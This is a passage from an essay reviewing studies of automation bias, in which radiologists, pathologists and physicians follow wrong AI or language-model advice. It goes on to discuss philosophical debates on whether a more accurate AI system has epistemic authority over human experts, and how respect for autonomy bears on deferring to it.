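When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have given the right answer 70% of the time, and only the very experienced group did better than that by using its own judgment, and only slightly.

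The experiment probably exaggerates how often radiologists follow wrong advice in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated, and that the first ten suggestions served to make it look credible. The system then gave wrong advice in 30% of cases, and the radiologists weren't warned that it had become less reliable, so they had some reason to trust it more than it deserved.

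A smaller study in Milan used a real AI system and found a similar pattern. Six radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* explains that the researchers secretly moved 30% of the system's ratings by one category so the errors would be plausible. According to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of these altered cases when the radiologists saw no explanation, and the least experienced were the most susceptible. With only two people at each level, one careless reader could account for the difference.

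Less experienced doctors may also gain the most when the advice is right, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes in a discussion of collapsed lungs. So whether AI advice does a junior doctor more good than harm depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

### Confidence and time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues also examined which pathology experts relied more on the AI. They measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1, much like the weight of advice, and sorted the experts into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15. Each step up in experience was associated with 0.06 less reliance, so the most experienced group would be about 0.18 below the least experienced. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less.

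This protection differs from the one Dratsch found. The experienced pathologists may have given less weight to all the predictions, right or wrong.

After the experts saw the AI's prediction, the association with confidence reversed, and those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates had relied on the AI more. They may have relied on it because they felt sure, or felt sure because their answer now matched the prediction. Either way, an expert's confidence after seeing advice is poor evidence that they have checked it.

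For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. These mistakes were larger under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. Average reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54. The difference in the size of the mistakes could partly be chance, because there were so few of them. The rise in reliance is better established, because it comes from nearly all the estimates.

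### Wrong advice from language models

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training doctors to use AI protects them from a language model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

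Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed recommendations. The gap was probably larger on the three altered cases alone, because both groups received the same recommendations for the other three.

The trial shows that doctors with this training still do worse with bad advice than with good advice. It had no group without AI, so part of the gap could come from good advice helping rather than bad advice doing harm. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without being enough. The follow-up trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a remedy on 72 physicians with similar training.

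In the kidney trial, by contrast, clinicians almost never gave up a correct diagnosis after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. They had recorded their own diagnoses first, whereas the physicians in Pakistan could read the recommendation first and Gaube's participants received advice along with the X-ray. Committing to an answer first gives people something to compare the advice with; otherwise they may look mainly for signs that the advice is right. The order of the steps is likely part of the explanation, but the planted errors may also have been more persuasive than GPT-5's own.

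Language models could be more misleading than older systems because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### False alarms and missed findings

Experience seems to protect people best against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when working alone, but only 23.3% with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern matches the mammography experiment, where inexperienced radiologists were especially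 likely to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

Experienced mammogram readers do much worse with AI software when it misses a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the software had got wrong. On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software.

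These readers had the skill to find most of those cancers, because they had done so six weeks earlier. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images less often with the software, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, but this change was small compared with the fall in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

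The same readers did better with the software on healthy women's mammograms where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software placed three false marks, with low to moderate suspicion scores. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the software. They may have treated a low score as reassurance. Every reader used the software in the second round, so the results could reflect some other change over the six weeks, but a general change in caution would not easily explain why readers missed so many more cancers.

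A false alarm points an expert to a specific spot, and knowledge of the field helps them see that the spot is harmless. To catch an omission, they have to search the whole image as carefully as if they had no software, which depends more on attention than on knowledge.

This difference helps explain why studies disagree about experience. Jovchevski and colleagues report that when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in 1998, the more experienced pilots made more omission errors. Experienced pilots of such aircraft have seen the automation work for years, which gives them reason to stop checking it. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had years of experience with mammograms but were new to the supposed AI system, so they had had little chance to become complacent about it.

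The pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers tried to create this feeling by making some pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. This makes it hard to find out from interviews whether an expert who followed wrong advice had checked the evidence, because the expert may sincerely describe a check that never happened.

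Researchers could separate the effects of experience in radiology from those of familiarity with the software by comparing radiologists who have read the same number of mammograms but have used the same software for different lengths of time. If familiarity with a reliable system makes people less vigilant, those who have used it longest should miss more of the cancers it fails to mark, even if they are just as good at dismissing its false alarms.

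## Whether greater accuracy gives AI authority over an expert

People are free to reject AI advice, but rejecting it isn't always reasonable. Suppose a radiologist knows that an AI system reads mammograms more accurately than they do, and the two disagree about an image. Some philosophers would say that the system has authority on the question, so the radiologist should adopt its answer and stop weighing their own reasons. If they are right, an expert's skill justifies rejecting AI advice only until the system is clearly more accurate than the expert.

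### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that legitimate authorities provide a service: they help people do what those people already have good reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions that an authority must meet:

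1. People act better on the reasons they already have if they try to follow the authority than if they don't (the normal justification thesis).
2. The authority bases its directives on those same reasons (the dependence thesis).
3. On the matter in question, acting on the right reasons is better than deciding for oneself (the independence condition).

According to Raz's preemption thesis, the directives of such an authority replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. Each directive gives the person a reason to follow it and a further reason not to act on considerations against it.

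The normal justification thesis supports the software's authority over a radiologist who would make more correct referrals by adopting its verdicts than by relying on their own reading. Raz applies the thesis person by person and subject by subject, so the same software could have authority over one radiologist but not over a better one, or on ordinary mammograms but not on those of women with implants. Where it did have authority, a radiologist who saw a worrying shadow on an image the software had cleared could think about the shadow but not act on it.

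Screening software satisfies the dependence thesis less easily. Whether to refer a woman depends on how likely she is to have cancer and on how much a needless biopsy or a delayed diagnosis would harm her. Software that only scores images does not account for those harms, so it has authority at most on whether the image shows cancer. A person still has to decide what to do.

The independence condition seems easy to meet here, because the woman's interest in a correct reading matters far more than the radiologist's interest in making the decision.

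Raz also says that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they can't reliably do better by following it. Kirby finds that Raz's writings conflict on whether people must actually believe that the authority is legitimate. If they must, the IT support tool that Allen and Choudhury tested had no authority over the workers, because nobody had told them how accurate it was. Placani (2021) doubts that meeting Raz's requirement is feasible. It may be easier to meet for diagnostic software than for governments, because researchers can test the software on cases with known answers and publish the results.

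### Authority over beliefs

Raz is mainly concerned with what people do, but a radiologist first has to decide what to believe about the image. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) extends Raz's account to beliefs. If I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, that person is an authority for me. Their belief should then replace my other reasons for or against believing the same thing.

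An authority of this kind doesn't have to be a person. Zagzebski says a GPS navigation system can be authoritative, although she thinks trust between people adds something important to authority.

Her main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which comes from Raz. Suppose an AI system reads 90% of mammograms correctly, a radiologist reads 80% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 mammograms they will disagree on 260, and the AI system will be right on 180 of those. If the radiologist always follows the AI system, they will be right 900 times, compared with 850 if they keep their own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

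Quigley's *Against Deference to Authority* (2023) describes a compromise that Raz considered and rejected. A person who tends to undervalue an authority's reasons could treat them as, say, 20% stronger than they seem before weighing them against their own reasons. Raz replied that this would help only when the adjustment changed the person's mind. When the person still contradicted the authority, they would keep making more mistakes than it did.

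In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren accepts preemption but rejects Zagzebski's way of justifying it. One of his objections is that people can also withhold judgment. Someone who does so whenever they disagree with an authority will miss some truths but avoid some errors. Zagzebski replies that authorities can withhold judgment too, and that people will do best by following them when they do. The German screening software works somewhat like this, since it gives some images neither an alert nor a "normal" tag, which leaves the radiologist no verdict to follow on those images.

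### What the track-record argument leaves out

The argument works only if the weaker party cannot tell which of the authority's answers to doubt. Raz acknowledges this by assuming that no other relevant information is available, but experts often have such information.

Suppose that in 50 of the 260 disagreements, the radiologist knows something missing from the software's data, such as an old operation, and is right in 40 of those 50. If they override the AI system in those 50 cases and follow it in all the others, they will be right 930 times in 1,000. A radiologist who is much less accurate than the AI system when working alone can therefore improve on it by using their own reasons. So an AI system's greater overall accuracy is not enough to justify preemption.

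The radiologist's opinion is useful even if they always adopt the AI system's answer, because it indicates how confident to be in that answer. In this example, the AI system is right 97% of the time when the two agree but only 69% of the time when they disagree. A radiologist who relied only on the AI system's record would be 90% confident every time, and would have no reason to order another scan for the patients whose diagnosis was most doubtful. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) reports Katherine Dormandy's more general point that an authority's opinion and an independent reason together support a conclusion better than the opinion does alone. Similarly, when numerical estimates are combined, the best weight for a more accurate adviser's estimate is usually less than 1.

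Defenders of preemption reply that an authority has probably considered a person's reasons already, so counting them again would be a mistake. Jäger doubts that this is a serious problem, because a person who learns that an authority finds their reason convincing gains new information. Double counting is a real danger with AI advice, though, as Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists. But people can correct for the overlap by giving their own view less weight, and they need to ignore it only if it adds nothing to the advice.

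Two other defenders, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, say that a question leaves an authority's domain once a lay person has an equally good way to answer it. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, anyone can look up and find that it isn't. Jäger points out that, oddly, the astronomer would also lose authority over people who looked up and saw the comet. The reply doesn't help radiologists much either, because they may use their own evidence when it is good enough but still have to work out when that is.

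Moderate critics such as Jäger accept that preemption can be sensible when a person has no idea of the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable, a description that fits many patients better than radiologists.

### Lange's alternative to preemption

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) accepts that some AI systems could be "artificial epistemic authorities" but rejects AI preemptionism, the view that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons. Lange thinks three standard objections to preemption are even stronger when the authority is an AI system.

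Authorities can overlook things that other people know. Users of an AI system with an impressive record may assume that it has already considered their reasons. The British mammogram readers who missed more cancers when the software had not marked them may have made this mistake. But Lange goes too far in saying that AI systems will always appear unquestionably superior. The national security professionals and many of the IT workers discounted advice that was better than their own judgment.

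Preemption can also trap people who trust the wrong authority. Jennifer Lackey raised this problem for people brought up in extremist communities, who may sincerely judge that their leaders know best. Lange thinks AI systems make it worse, because they can shape what users see and don't show warning signs such as hesitation. Some AI systems do state how confident they are, but their stated confidence was a poor guide for the quiz teams.

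The remaining objection is that preemption makes people set aside good reasons without giving them new ones. A doctor who drops their own medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained AI diagnosis cannot support that diagnosis on medical grounds. If a patient asks why, the doctor can only cite the AI system's record of accuracy.

Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, which treats the AI system's output as one reason to combine with the user's own. In practice, users should defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

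- The question lies outside the area in which researchers have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. In all other cases the user defers, so their own reasons don't affect the answer they adopt. Deferring seems right for a radiologist who disagrees with a more accurate AI system but can't point to anything it might have missed, because overriding the system in such cases would do more harm than good on average. But the disagreement should make the radiologist less confident, and the rule doesn't provide for this.

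Lange thinks that few current AI systems qualify as authorities, although specialised medical imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical testing. Greater accuracy alone would not be enough, because Lange also expects ongoing checks on a system's reliability and a way for users to tell when they should stop deferring to it.

### Who can recognise the exceptions

Lange does not compare experts with lay people, but the four situations are not equally easy for both to recognise.

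Someone has to know both what the developers tested a system on and what kind of case they are looking at to notice that the case falls outside what was tested. Anyone can look up the test data if the developers publish it, but it takes a radiologist, for example, to recognise an unusual tumour.

Experts are also better placed to notice recurring errors, because they see many cases. Some radiologists say they have learned where their software tends to go wrong. But the bail judges saw many cases too, and most of them could not improve on the algorithm. A hospital that compares the software's ratings with patients' later diagnoses will detect a recurring error more reliably than any one radiologist can.

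Lay people can discover a disagreement between authorities by asking for a second opinion. Figures from Berger and colleagues suggest that this is worth doing. When one person disagreed with the AI system, the system was correct about 62% of the time. When a second person who had not seen the system's answer also disagreed with it, the system was correct only about half the time. Lay people will find it harder to judge whether the second adviser is as reliable as the AI system.

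Experts can reasonably count themselves as the other authority if they are about as accurate as the AI system, but then it has no authority over them anyway. Jäger says that an authority needs a substantial lead, so someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. If the AI system is far more accurate, even a senior radiologist who disagrees with it doesn't count as a comparable authority, because authority depends on how the two compare with each other, not with most people.

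Raz's example of an expert exception follows the same logic. Quigley explains that, on Raz's account, drug laws may have no authority over a pharmacologist deciding whether a drug is safe to take, because the pharmacologist knows more than the law reflects. An expert who knew less than an AI system would have no such exemption.

Lay people sometimes have the best independent reasons. Quigley calls it accidental expertise when a person with no general skill in a field happens to know something important about one case. For example, a patient may know that the mark on her mammogram is a scar from an operation that isn't in her records.

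Lay people can also notice when an authority contradicts itself. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discouraged the public from wearing masks, apparently to preserve supplies for medical staff. Zeynep Tufekci, an academic with no medical credentials, argued in the *New York Times* that the guidance made no sense, since masks that protected medical staff should also be useful to other people. The agency later changed its advice. Jäger reports Grundmann's view that lay people can always check an authority by looking for logical mistakes, conflicts with other fields or disagreement among authorities.

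Experts will probably meet Lange's conditions more often than lay people, which would give them more room to depart from AI advice. But each departure needs a specific reason to justify it, and a patient with such a reason is better placed to object than a radiologist without one. Experts can also see exceptions where there are none. And an expert who checks every answer relies little on the AI's authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a similar tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority.

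### Whether AI can be an authority at all

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that artificial epistemic authorities are possible. Lange associates him with the kind of view on which someone is an authority by being better placed to provide reliable knowledge. An AI system could meet that standard without having beliefs or intending to communicate. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) rejects Hauswald's case as applied to large language models, arguing that an authority must be able to take responsibility for what it says.

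*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) argues that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. High accuracy therefore doesn't oblige people to rely on an AI system's predictions. But a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. According to a summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, the AI system itself can have only weak authority, in certain contexts.

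Understanding matters for some of what authorities do. Jäger describes teachers who help people see where their reasoning went wrong, which takes more than supplying correct answers. A system that only scores images cannot help a junior radiologist in this way.

An adviser can be worth following even if it lacks understanding. A doctor would not average a thermometer's reading with a guess made by touching the patient's forehead, although nobody thinks the thermometer is an expert. Majszak and Sartori (2026) make a related point in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, where they defend comparing AI systems with human experts. They say the comparison is meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, and that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

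Even if Ferrario and colleagues are right about expertise, a radiologist needs a good reason to reject a more accurate system's answer. Their hybrid gives the radiologist a larger role, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person to an AI system more accurate than that person usually lowers performance.

### Following by habit

Quigley argues that people do better when they follow an authority by habit, and can interrupt that habit, than under strict preemption. The argument is about obeying the law, but it also applies to AI advice.

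Raz allows people to disobey when an authority's mistake is so clear that they can recognise it without working through the reasons. Quigley objects that many mistakes only look suspicious, and the sensible response to those is to think about them. But someone who has to examine the case to find out whether the authority's directive is binding is already weighing the reasons that preemption was supposed to exclude.

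Relying on the software out of habit avoids this problem. Commuters usually take the same route without reconsidering it, but they consider alternatives if they see roadworks ahead. Similarly, a radiologist could accept the software's rating by default until something about an image seemed odd, then consider everything they knew, including the software's record. They might still decide to accept the rating. But if they noticed that a suspicious mark was an old scar, they could use that fact, whereas strict preemption would require them to set it aside.

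Quigley also suggests guarding against bias by letting people disobey only if they are, say, more than 75% confident that the authority is wrong. For this to work with AI advice, the radiologist's confidence must already take the AI system's accuracy into account. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is an 80% chance that a woman has cancer, and then a system that is right 99% of the time, for healthy and sick women alike, says that she doesn't. If its evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the chance of cancer falls to about 4%. A radiologist who still felt 80% sure that she had cancer would pass Quigley's test, but only by ignoring the advice.

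The main weakness of a habit is that people reconsider it only when something interrupts it. A false alarm gives the radiologist a spot to check, but a missed cancer produces no such prompt. Quigley acknowledges that habits can become too entrenched, and a habit of accepting "normal" ratings could do so without anyone noticing. Following an AI system by habit is therefore safer when it raises an alert than when it clears an image.

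### Where the argument from accuracy stops

Measurements of accuracy can show that people would make fewer mistakes by following an AI system, but not that Raz's independence condition is met, because that condition depends on how much it matters that people decide for themselves.

Raz includes the condition because he thinks people partly create their own lives through the projects, commitments and relationships they choose. This sometimes gives them a reason to make a decision themselves, even if someone else would make it better. But he doesn't think they must decide everything for themselves, and he rejects the anarchist claim, associated with Robert Paul Wolff, that obeying authority is incompatible with autonomy. In his view, people who follow a legitimate authority still rely on their own judgment, because they use it to recognise the authority.

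Suppose the radiologist is right about the shadow, and the woman has to choose between two treatments. An AI system might predict better than she can which one she will be happier with in five years. Under the normal justification thesis, she should then follow the system's advice. But the choice may affect her work, her body and whether she can have children, and making it herself could matter more than following the better prediction. If the system were more accurate, she would have more to lose by ignoring its advice, but its accuracy would not be a measure of how much it matters that she decides for herself.

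A radiologist, by contrast, reads a mammogram for the woman's sake, and the result affects her life, not the radiologist's. If an AI system would read it better without them, the radiologist's wish to decide is a weak reason to leave the decision with them. A stronger reason would have to rest on something other than their accuracy.

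## Respect for autonomy whatever a person's expertise

Defenders of the argument from autonomy disagree about what equal respect for persons forbids. It might forbid following AI advice without judging it, or it might only forbid letting an AI system decide alone.

### Two kinds of respect

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes that people call respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that one of them, appraisal respect, means thinking highly of someone. It comes in degrees, and people can earn it or lose it. It mainly concerns moral character, but admiring a radiologist's skill is a similar attitude because it also depends on how well the radiologist meets a standard.

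Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act. The fact can be a social position, as when people in a courtroom stand for a judge they think incompetent. It can also be simply that someone is a person, in which case everyone, including the defendant and the judge, has an equal claim to respect.

In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Mordacci prefers to distinguish hierarchical from egalitarian respect. He treats the hierarchical idea as basic and credits Enlightenment thinkers, above all Immanuel Kant, with the decisive shift to an egalitarian one.

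Philosophers often base people's equal claim to respect for their autonomy on abilities, such as being able to decide what matters and act on it. People have these abilities to different degrees, but Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that everyone who has enough of them has the same full right to self-determination, and that ability beyond this threshold adds nothing to the right. A radiologist with 20 years' experience and a patient who has never seen a scan are normally both above the threshold.

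This is why a demand based on recognition respect cannot vary with expertise:

1. People have a claim to recognition respect because they are persons.
2. An expert is no more and no less a person than a novice.
3. So if this respect forbids people to hand a certain decision to an AI system, it forbids experts and novices alike.

The duty to respect autonomy may have exceptions even if it applies equally to everyone. Laitinen and Sahlgren think a weightier duty can override it. If saving lives justified handing over a decision, it could do so for experts and novices alike.

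A rule against following advice that you have good reason to think wrong applies to everyone, but a radiologist will have such a reason more often than a patient. Equal respect could therefore leave experts less free to defer to AI than novices, which is the opposite of what the argument from experience suggests.

### Kant on dignity and thinking for oneself

Kant held that persons have dignity, which, unlike the price of a thing, does not depend on usefulness to others. Neither achievement nor failure can therefore change it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most readers of Kant trace this dignity to people's abilities to set goals by reason and to be autonomous. Kant used "autonomy" to mean people's ability to recognise moral laws through their own reason and to act on them. This is narrower than personal autonomy, which covers all of a person's beliefs and actions.

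In *What is Enlightenment* (1784), Kant urged people to "have the courage to use your own understanding". He complained that many people let a book, a pastor or a doctor think for them, which he blamed on laziness and cowardice.

Kant blamed people for letting others think for them out of laziness or cowardice, not for lacking knowledge. A patient who accepts a diagnosis because she cannot read the scan is neither lazy nor cowardly, but a radiologist who could read it and accepts the software's rating to save trouble is much closer to what Kant criticized.

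### What AI systems and their makers should do

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that today's AI systems cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, because they are not moral agents and have no duties. But standards can apply to them, as they do to clocks. A clock ought to show the right time, although it has no duty to do so, and the clockmaker has a duty to make clocks that work. In the same way, AI systems ought not to obstruct people's autonomy, and designers, sellers, users and legislators have duties to see that they don't.

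Laitinen and Sahlgren set the standard for an AI system by asking what a moral agent in its place would owe the people it affects. Such an agent should not coerce or manipulate people, or treat them as incapable of deciding, so an AI system should not have those effects either. People also need enough information to judge their own situation, especially when the stakes are high. The IT support workers lacked this information because their company never told them how accurate their tool was.

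One of Laitinen and Sahlgren's standards is that AI systems should discourage people from willingly deferring instead of forming their own judgment. Yet they also say that delegating a task can be an autonomous choice if the person makes it deliberately and without coercion or manipulation. The standard therefore makes more sense as a warning against thoughtless deference than as a ban on all deference.

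### Wolff's duty to decide for oneself

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought that people owe it to themselves, and not only to others, to make their own decisions. Wolff (1970), in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, argues as follows:

1. People can choose how to act and can reason about their choices, so they have a duty to take responsibility for their actions.
2. Taking responsibility means trying to work out what one ought to do, and making the final decision oneself.
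3. Obeying an authority means doing what it commands because it commands it.
4. So nobody can obey an authority and fulfil this duty at the same time.

Wolff concludes that no state has a right to its citizens' obedience, and that no authority can relieve people of the duty to decide for themselves. People who let someone else decide give up their autonomy, but they are still responsible for what they do. A radiologist who signs off a scan because the software cleared it is as responsible for the result as one who examined the scan.

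Following advice is compatible with Wolff's duty, provided that people decide for themselves whether the advice is good. Wolff imagines a passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders because confusion would be dangerous. The passenger isn't obeying, in Wolff's sense, because they would do the same if everyone else were following another passenger's orders. Similarly, a radiologist who has studied the software's record could decide to follow its ratings because this will help more women. The radiologist would be acting on a reason they had judged for themselves, even if they never overrode a rating.

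Wolff is stricter about moral advice. Wolff says people should learn about their moral obligations as mathematicians learn from one another, by following the argument and seeing that it is valid, and not as people learn from an explorer, by believing reports of places they cannot see. AI advice about whether a shadow is cancer is more like an explorer's report, because that is a question of fact. But whether a 5% chance of cancer justifies a biopsy is partly a question of values, so Wolff's argument gives people more reason to answer it themselves.

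Wolff also concedes that it is reasonable for patients to put themselves in a doctor's hands, even though they give up their autonomy about their health by doing so. He even wonders whether keeping that autonomy is ever reasonable in a world of technical expertise. His view therefore offers little support for forbidding deference to a diagnostic system, since people defer to such a system because of its technical skill.

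In *Notes on Anarchism II*, the philosopher Vallicella objects that on Wolff's view nobody should ever submit to a person with better moral judgment. One example is a teenager whose wise parents order her to do something for her own good. Wolff can answer that children are responsible only as far as their reason has developed. The objection is harder to answer for an adult whose strong passions regularly cloud their judgment.

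### Bearing the moral weight

For Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), respect for the decision subject is a reason not to leave grave decisions to AI. The argument concerns people with special duties to one another, such as doctors and their patients or judges and defendants:

1. Every decision subject has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision is grave, respecting that person requires someone to bear its moral weight. This means endorsing the decision, taking responsibility for it and appreciating what it will do to that person's life.
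3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. So leaving the decision to an AI system fails to respect the person, even if a human expert would have decided identically.

Susienka gives the example of a person sentenced to life in prison. Even if the sentence is correct, the prisoner has lost something if nobody who understands what a life sentence means decided on it. This loss doesn't depend on a mistake, so it differs from the worry, often raised by critics of AI, that nobody will answer for its mistakes.

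Susienka accepts that AI systems can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotions and human vulnerability. Even if a future system could bear moral weight, people would still have to ask whether they should hand it duties they owe one another.

Susienka thinks that leaving grave decisions to AI also harms the people who would otherwise make them. Judges who must apply a law to the person in front of them keep facing the question of whether the law is good. If AI systems worked out citizens' preferences from data and acted on them, citizens might stop feeling responsible for their society.

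For these reasons Susienka defends a moral right to have a human decide at least some serious cases, probably those about people's liberty, health and relationships. The public should debate which ones. Susienka does not claim that this right already exists in law, and accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option.

Susienka doubts that giving a person the power to override the system satisfies this right, because people may be reluctant to intervene and may take the blame for a system they only partly control. The evidence on reluctance is mixed. Pathologists and radiologists have followed wrong advice, but most of the bail judges overrode their algorithm more than was good for their decisions.

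The argument does not limit how much a person may rely on AI advice. A judge who adopts the recommendation of a risk score can bear the moral weight of the decision if they read the score and think about the defendant, but does not if they only announce the score. A human decision does not guarantee recognition either, since a judge can rush through cases without thinking about the people in them.

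The second premise is also more convincing for some parts of a decision than for others. A radiologist who reads hundreds of mammograms may never meet the women, so any recognition a woman receives will probably come from the doctor who explains the result and discusses what to do next. Susienka's argument therefore gives the woman a stronger claim to that conversation than to having a person read her mammogram.

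Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, claiming that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". This goes too far, because if nine out of ten lumps with a certain shape are cancerous, that is a strong reason to examine another lump with that shape. Doctors reason this way too. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a decision based on statistics can still treat someone as an individual if the information captures the morally important facts about them in enough detail. A prediction based mainly on a defendant's postcode would probably fail this test.

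### Deferring against one's own assessment

Jovchevski and colleagues object to a narrower kind of deference, strong automation bias, in which people follow a system even though they have seen evidence against its advice. They argue that this can undermine the autonomy of the person who defers and can also wrong the people affected.

Their main example is a radiologist whose software rates a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both well-established warning signs. They conclude that the nodule is probably not benign, yet discharge the patient without follow-up because they believe the system knows better. The argument from consistency is:

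1. People act autonomously only if they are not guided by beliefs that they could easily see are incompatible.
2. The radiologist's belief that the patient needs follow-up is incompatible with discharging the patient.
3. So the radiologist does not discharge the patient autonomously.

Jovchevski and colleagues recognise that this works only if the radiologist is sure enough of the warning signs. An unsure radiologist who trusts the system more than their own judgment can defer without inconsistency. A confident radiologist can too, if the rating convinces them that the nodule is probably benign. Deferring is inconsistent only if the radiologist still thinks, after considering the rating, that the patient needs follow-up.

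A further argument is about the ability to revise beliefs, and it can apply to unsure people too:

1. People hold their beliefs autonomously only if they can revise them when the evidence changes.
2. Trust in an AI system rests on beliefs about how often it is right.
3. So if someone's trust stays the same however many mistakes they see, there is reason to doubt that it is autonomous.

One mistake is not enough to show this, because even a very good system is sometimes wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues say that trust should fall once repeated mistakes pass some threshold, but don't say where it lies. Suppose a radiologist believes that a system is right 90% of the time. In 100 cases they should expect about ten mistakes, and 12 or 13 would not be surprising. If they found 20 and trusted the system as much as before, something would be wrong with how they were forming their beliefs, because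 a system that was right 90% of the time would make that many mistakes less than once in 300 sets of 100 cases. However, the radiologist could only adjust their trust if they learned about the mistakes, and many experts don't learn about them.

The remaining argument about autonomy concerns people's standing as decision-makers:

1. To act autonomously, people must regard themselves as having the authority to make the decision.
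2. Workplaces can weaken this attitude, for example by requiring staff to justify every departure from a system's recommendation.
3. So someone who defers despite contrary evidence may no longer see the decision as theirs to make, and then does not act autonomously.

The reputation of computers may contribute to this. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 84 students read identical reasoning and rated it more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a person.

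But this argument cannot show that any particular act of deference lacks autonomy. A confident senior doctor may defer because the system has a better record, without losing self-respect. The argument works better as a criticism of how institutions treat their staff. If a hospital requires doctors to explain in writing why they rejected a rating, but never why they accepted one, a doctor's agreement shows little about what they think.

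Their moral argument is about the people affected:

1. When a decision could gravely harm someone, the person making it has a duty to justify it to those affected.
2. The justification must rest on reasons about the case itself.
3. Someone who saw evidence against the system's advice and followed it only because the system is usually right cannot give such a justification.
4. So that person fails in their duty.

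Jovchevski and colleagues borrow part of this argument from the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics say that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a human life, so a person must decide whether to kill. That person has to use moral judgment, because someone who approves every target gives the victims no more consideration than the machine would.

The sharp line between reasons about the case and the system's record is harder to defend. If a system is right about 98% of nodules that look like this one, that is evidence about this nodule. A doctor who told the patient this, and explained why the warning signs didn't outweigh it, would have given a reasonable justification. The failure is ignoring the warning signs or being unable to say why they didn't matter.

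Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI system may be rational when it reliably does much better than people at a task they cannot check, or could check only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. In such cases, human intervention might even be undesirable. They also accept that people may follow advice after thinking critically about it.

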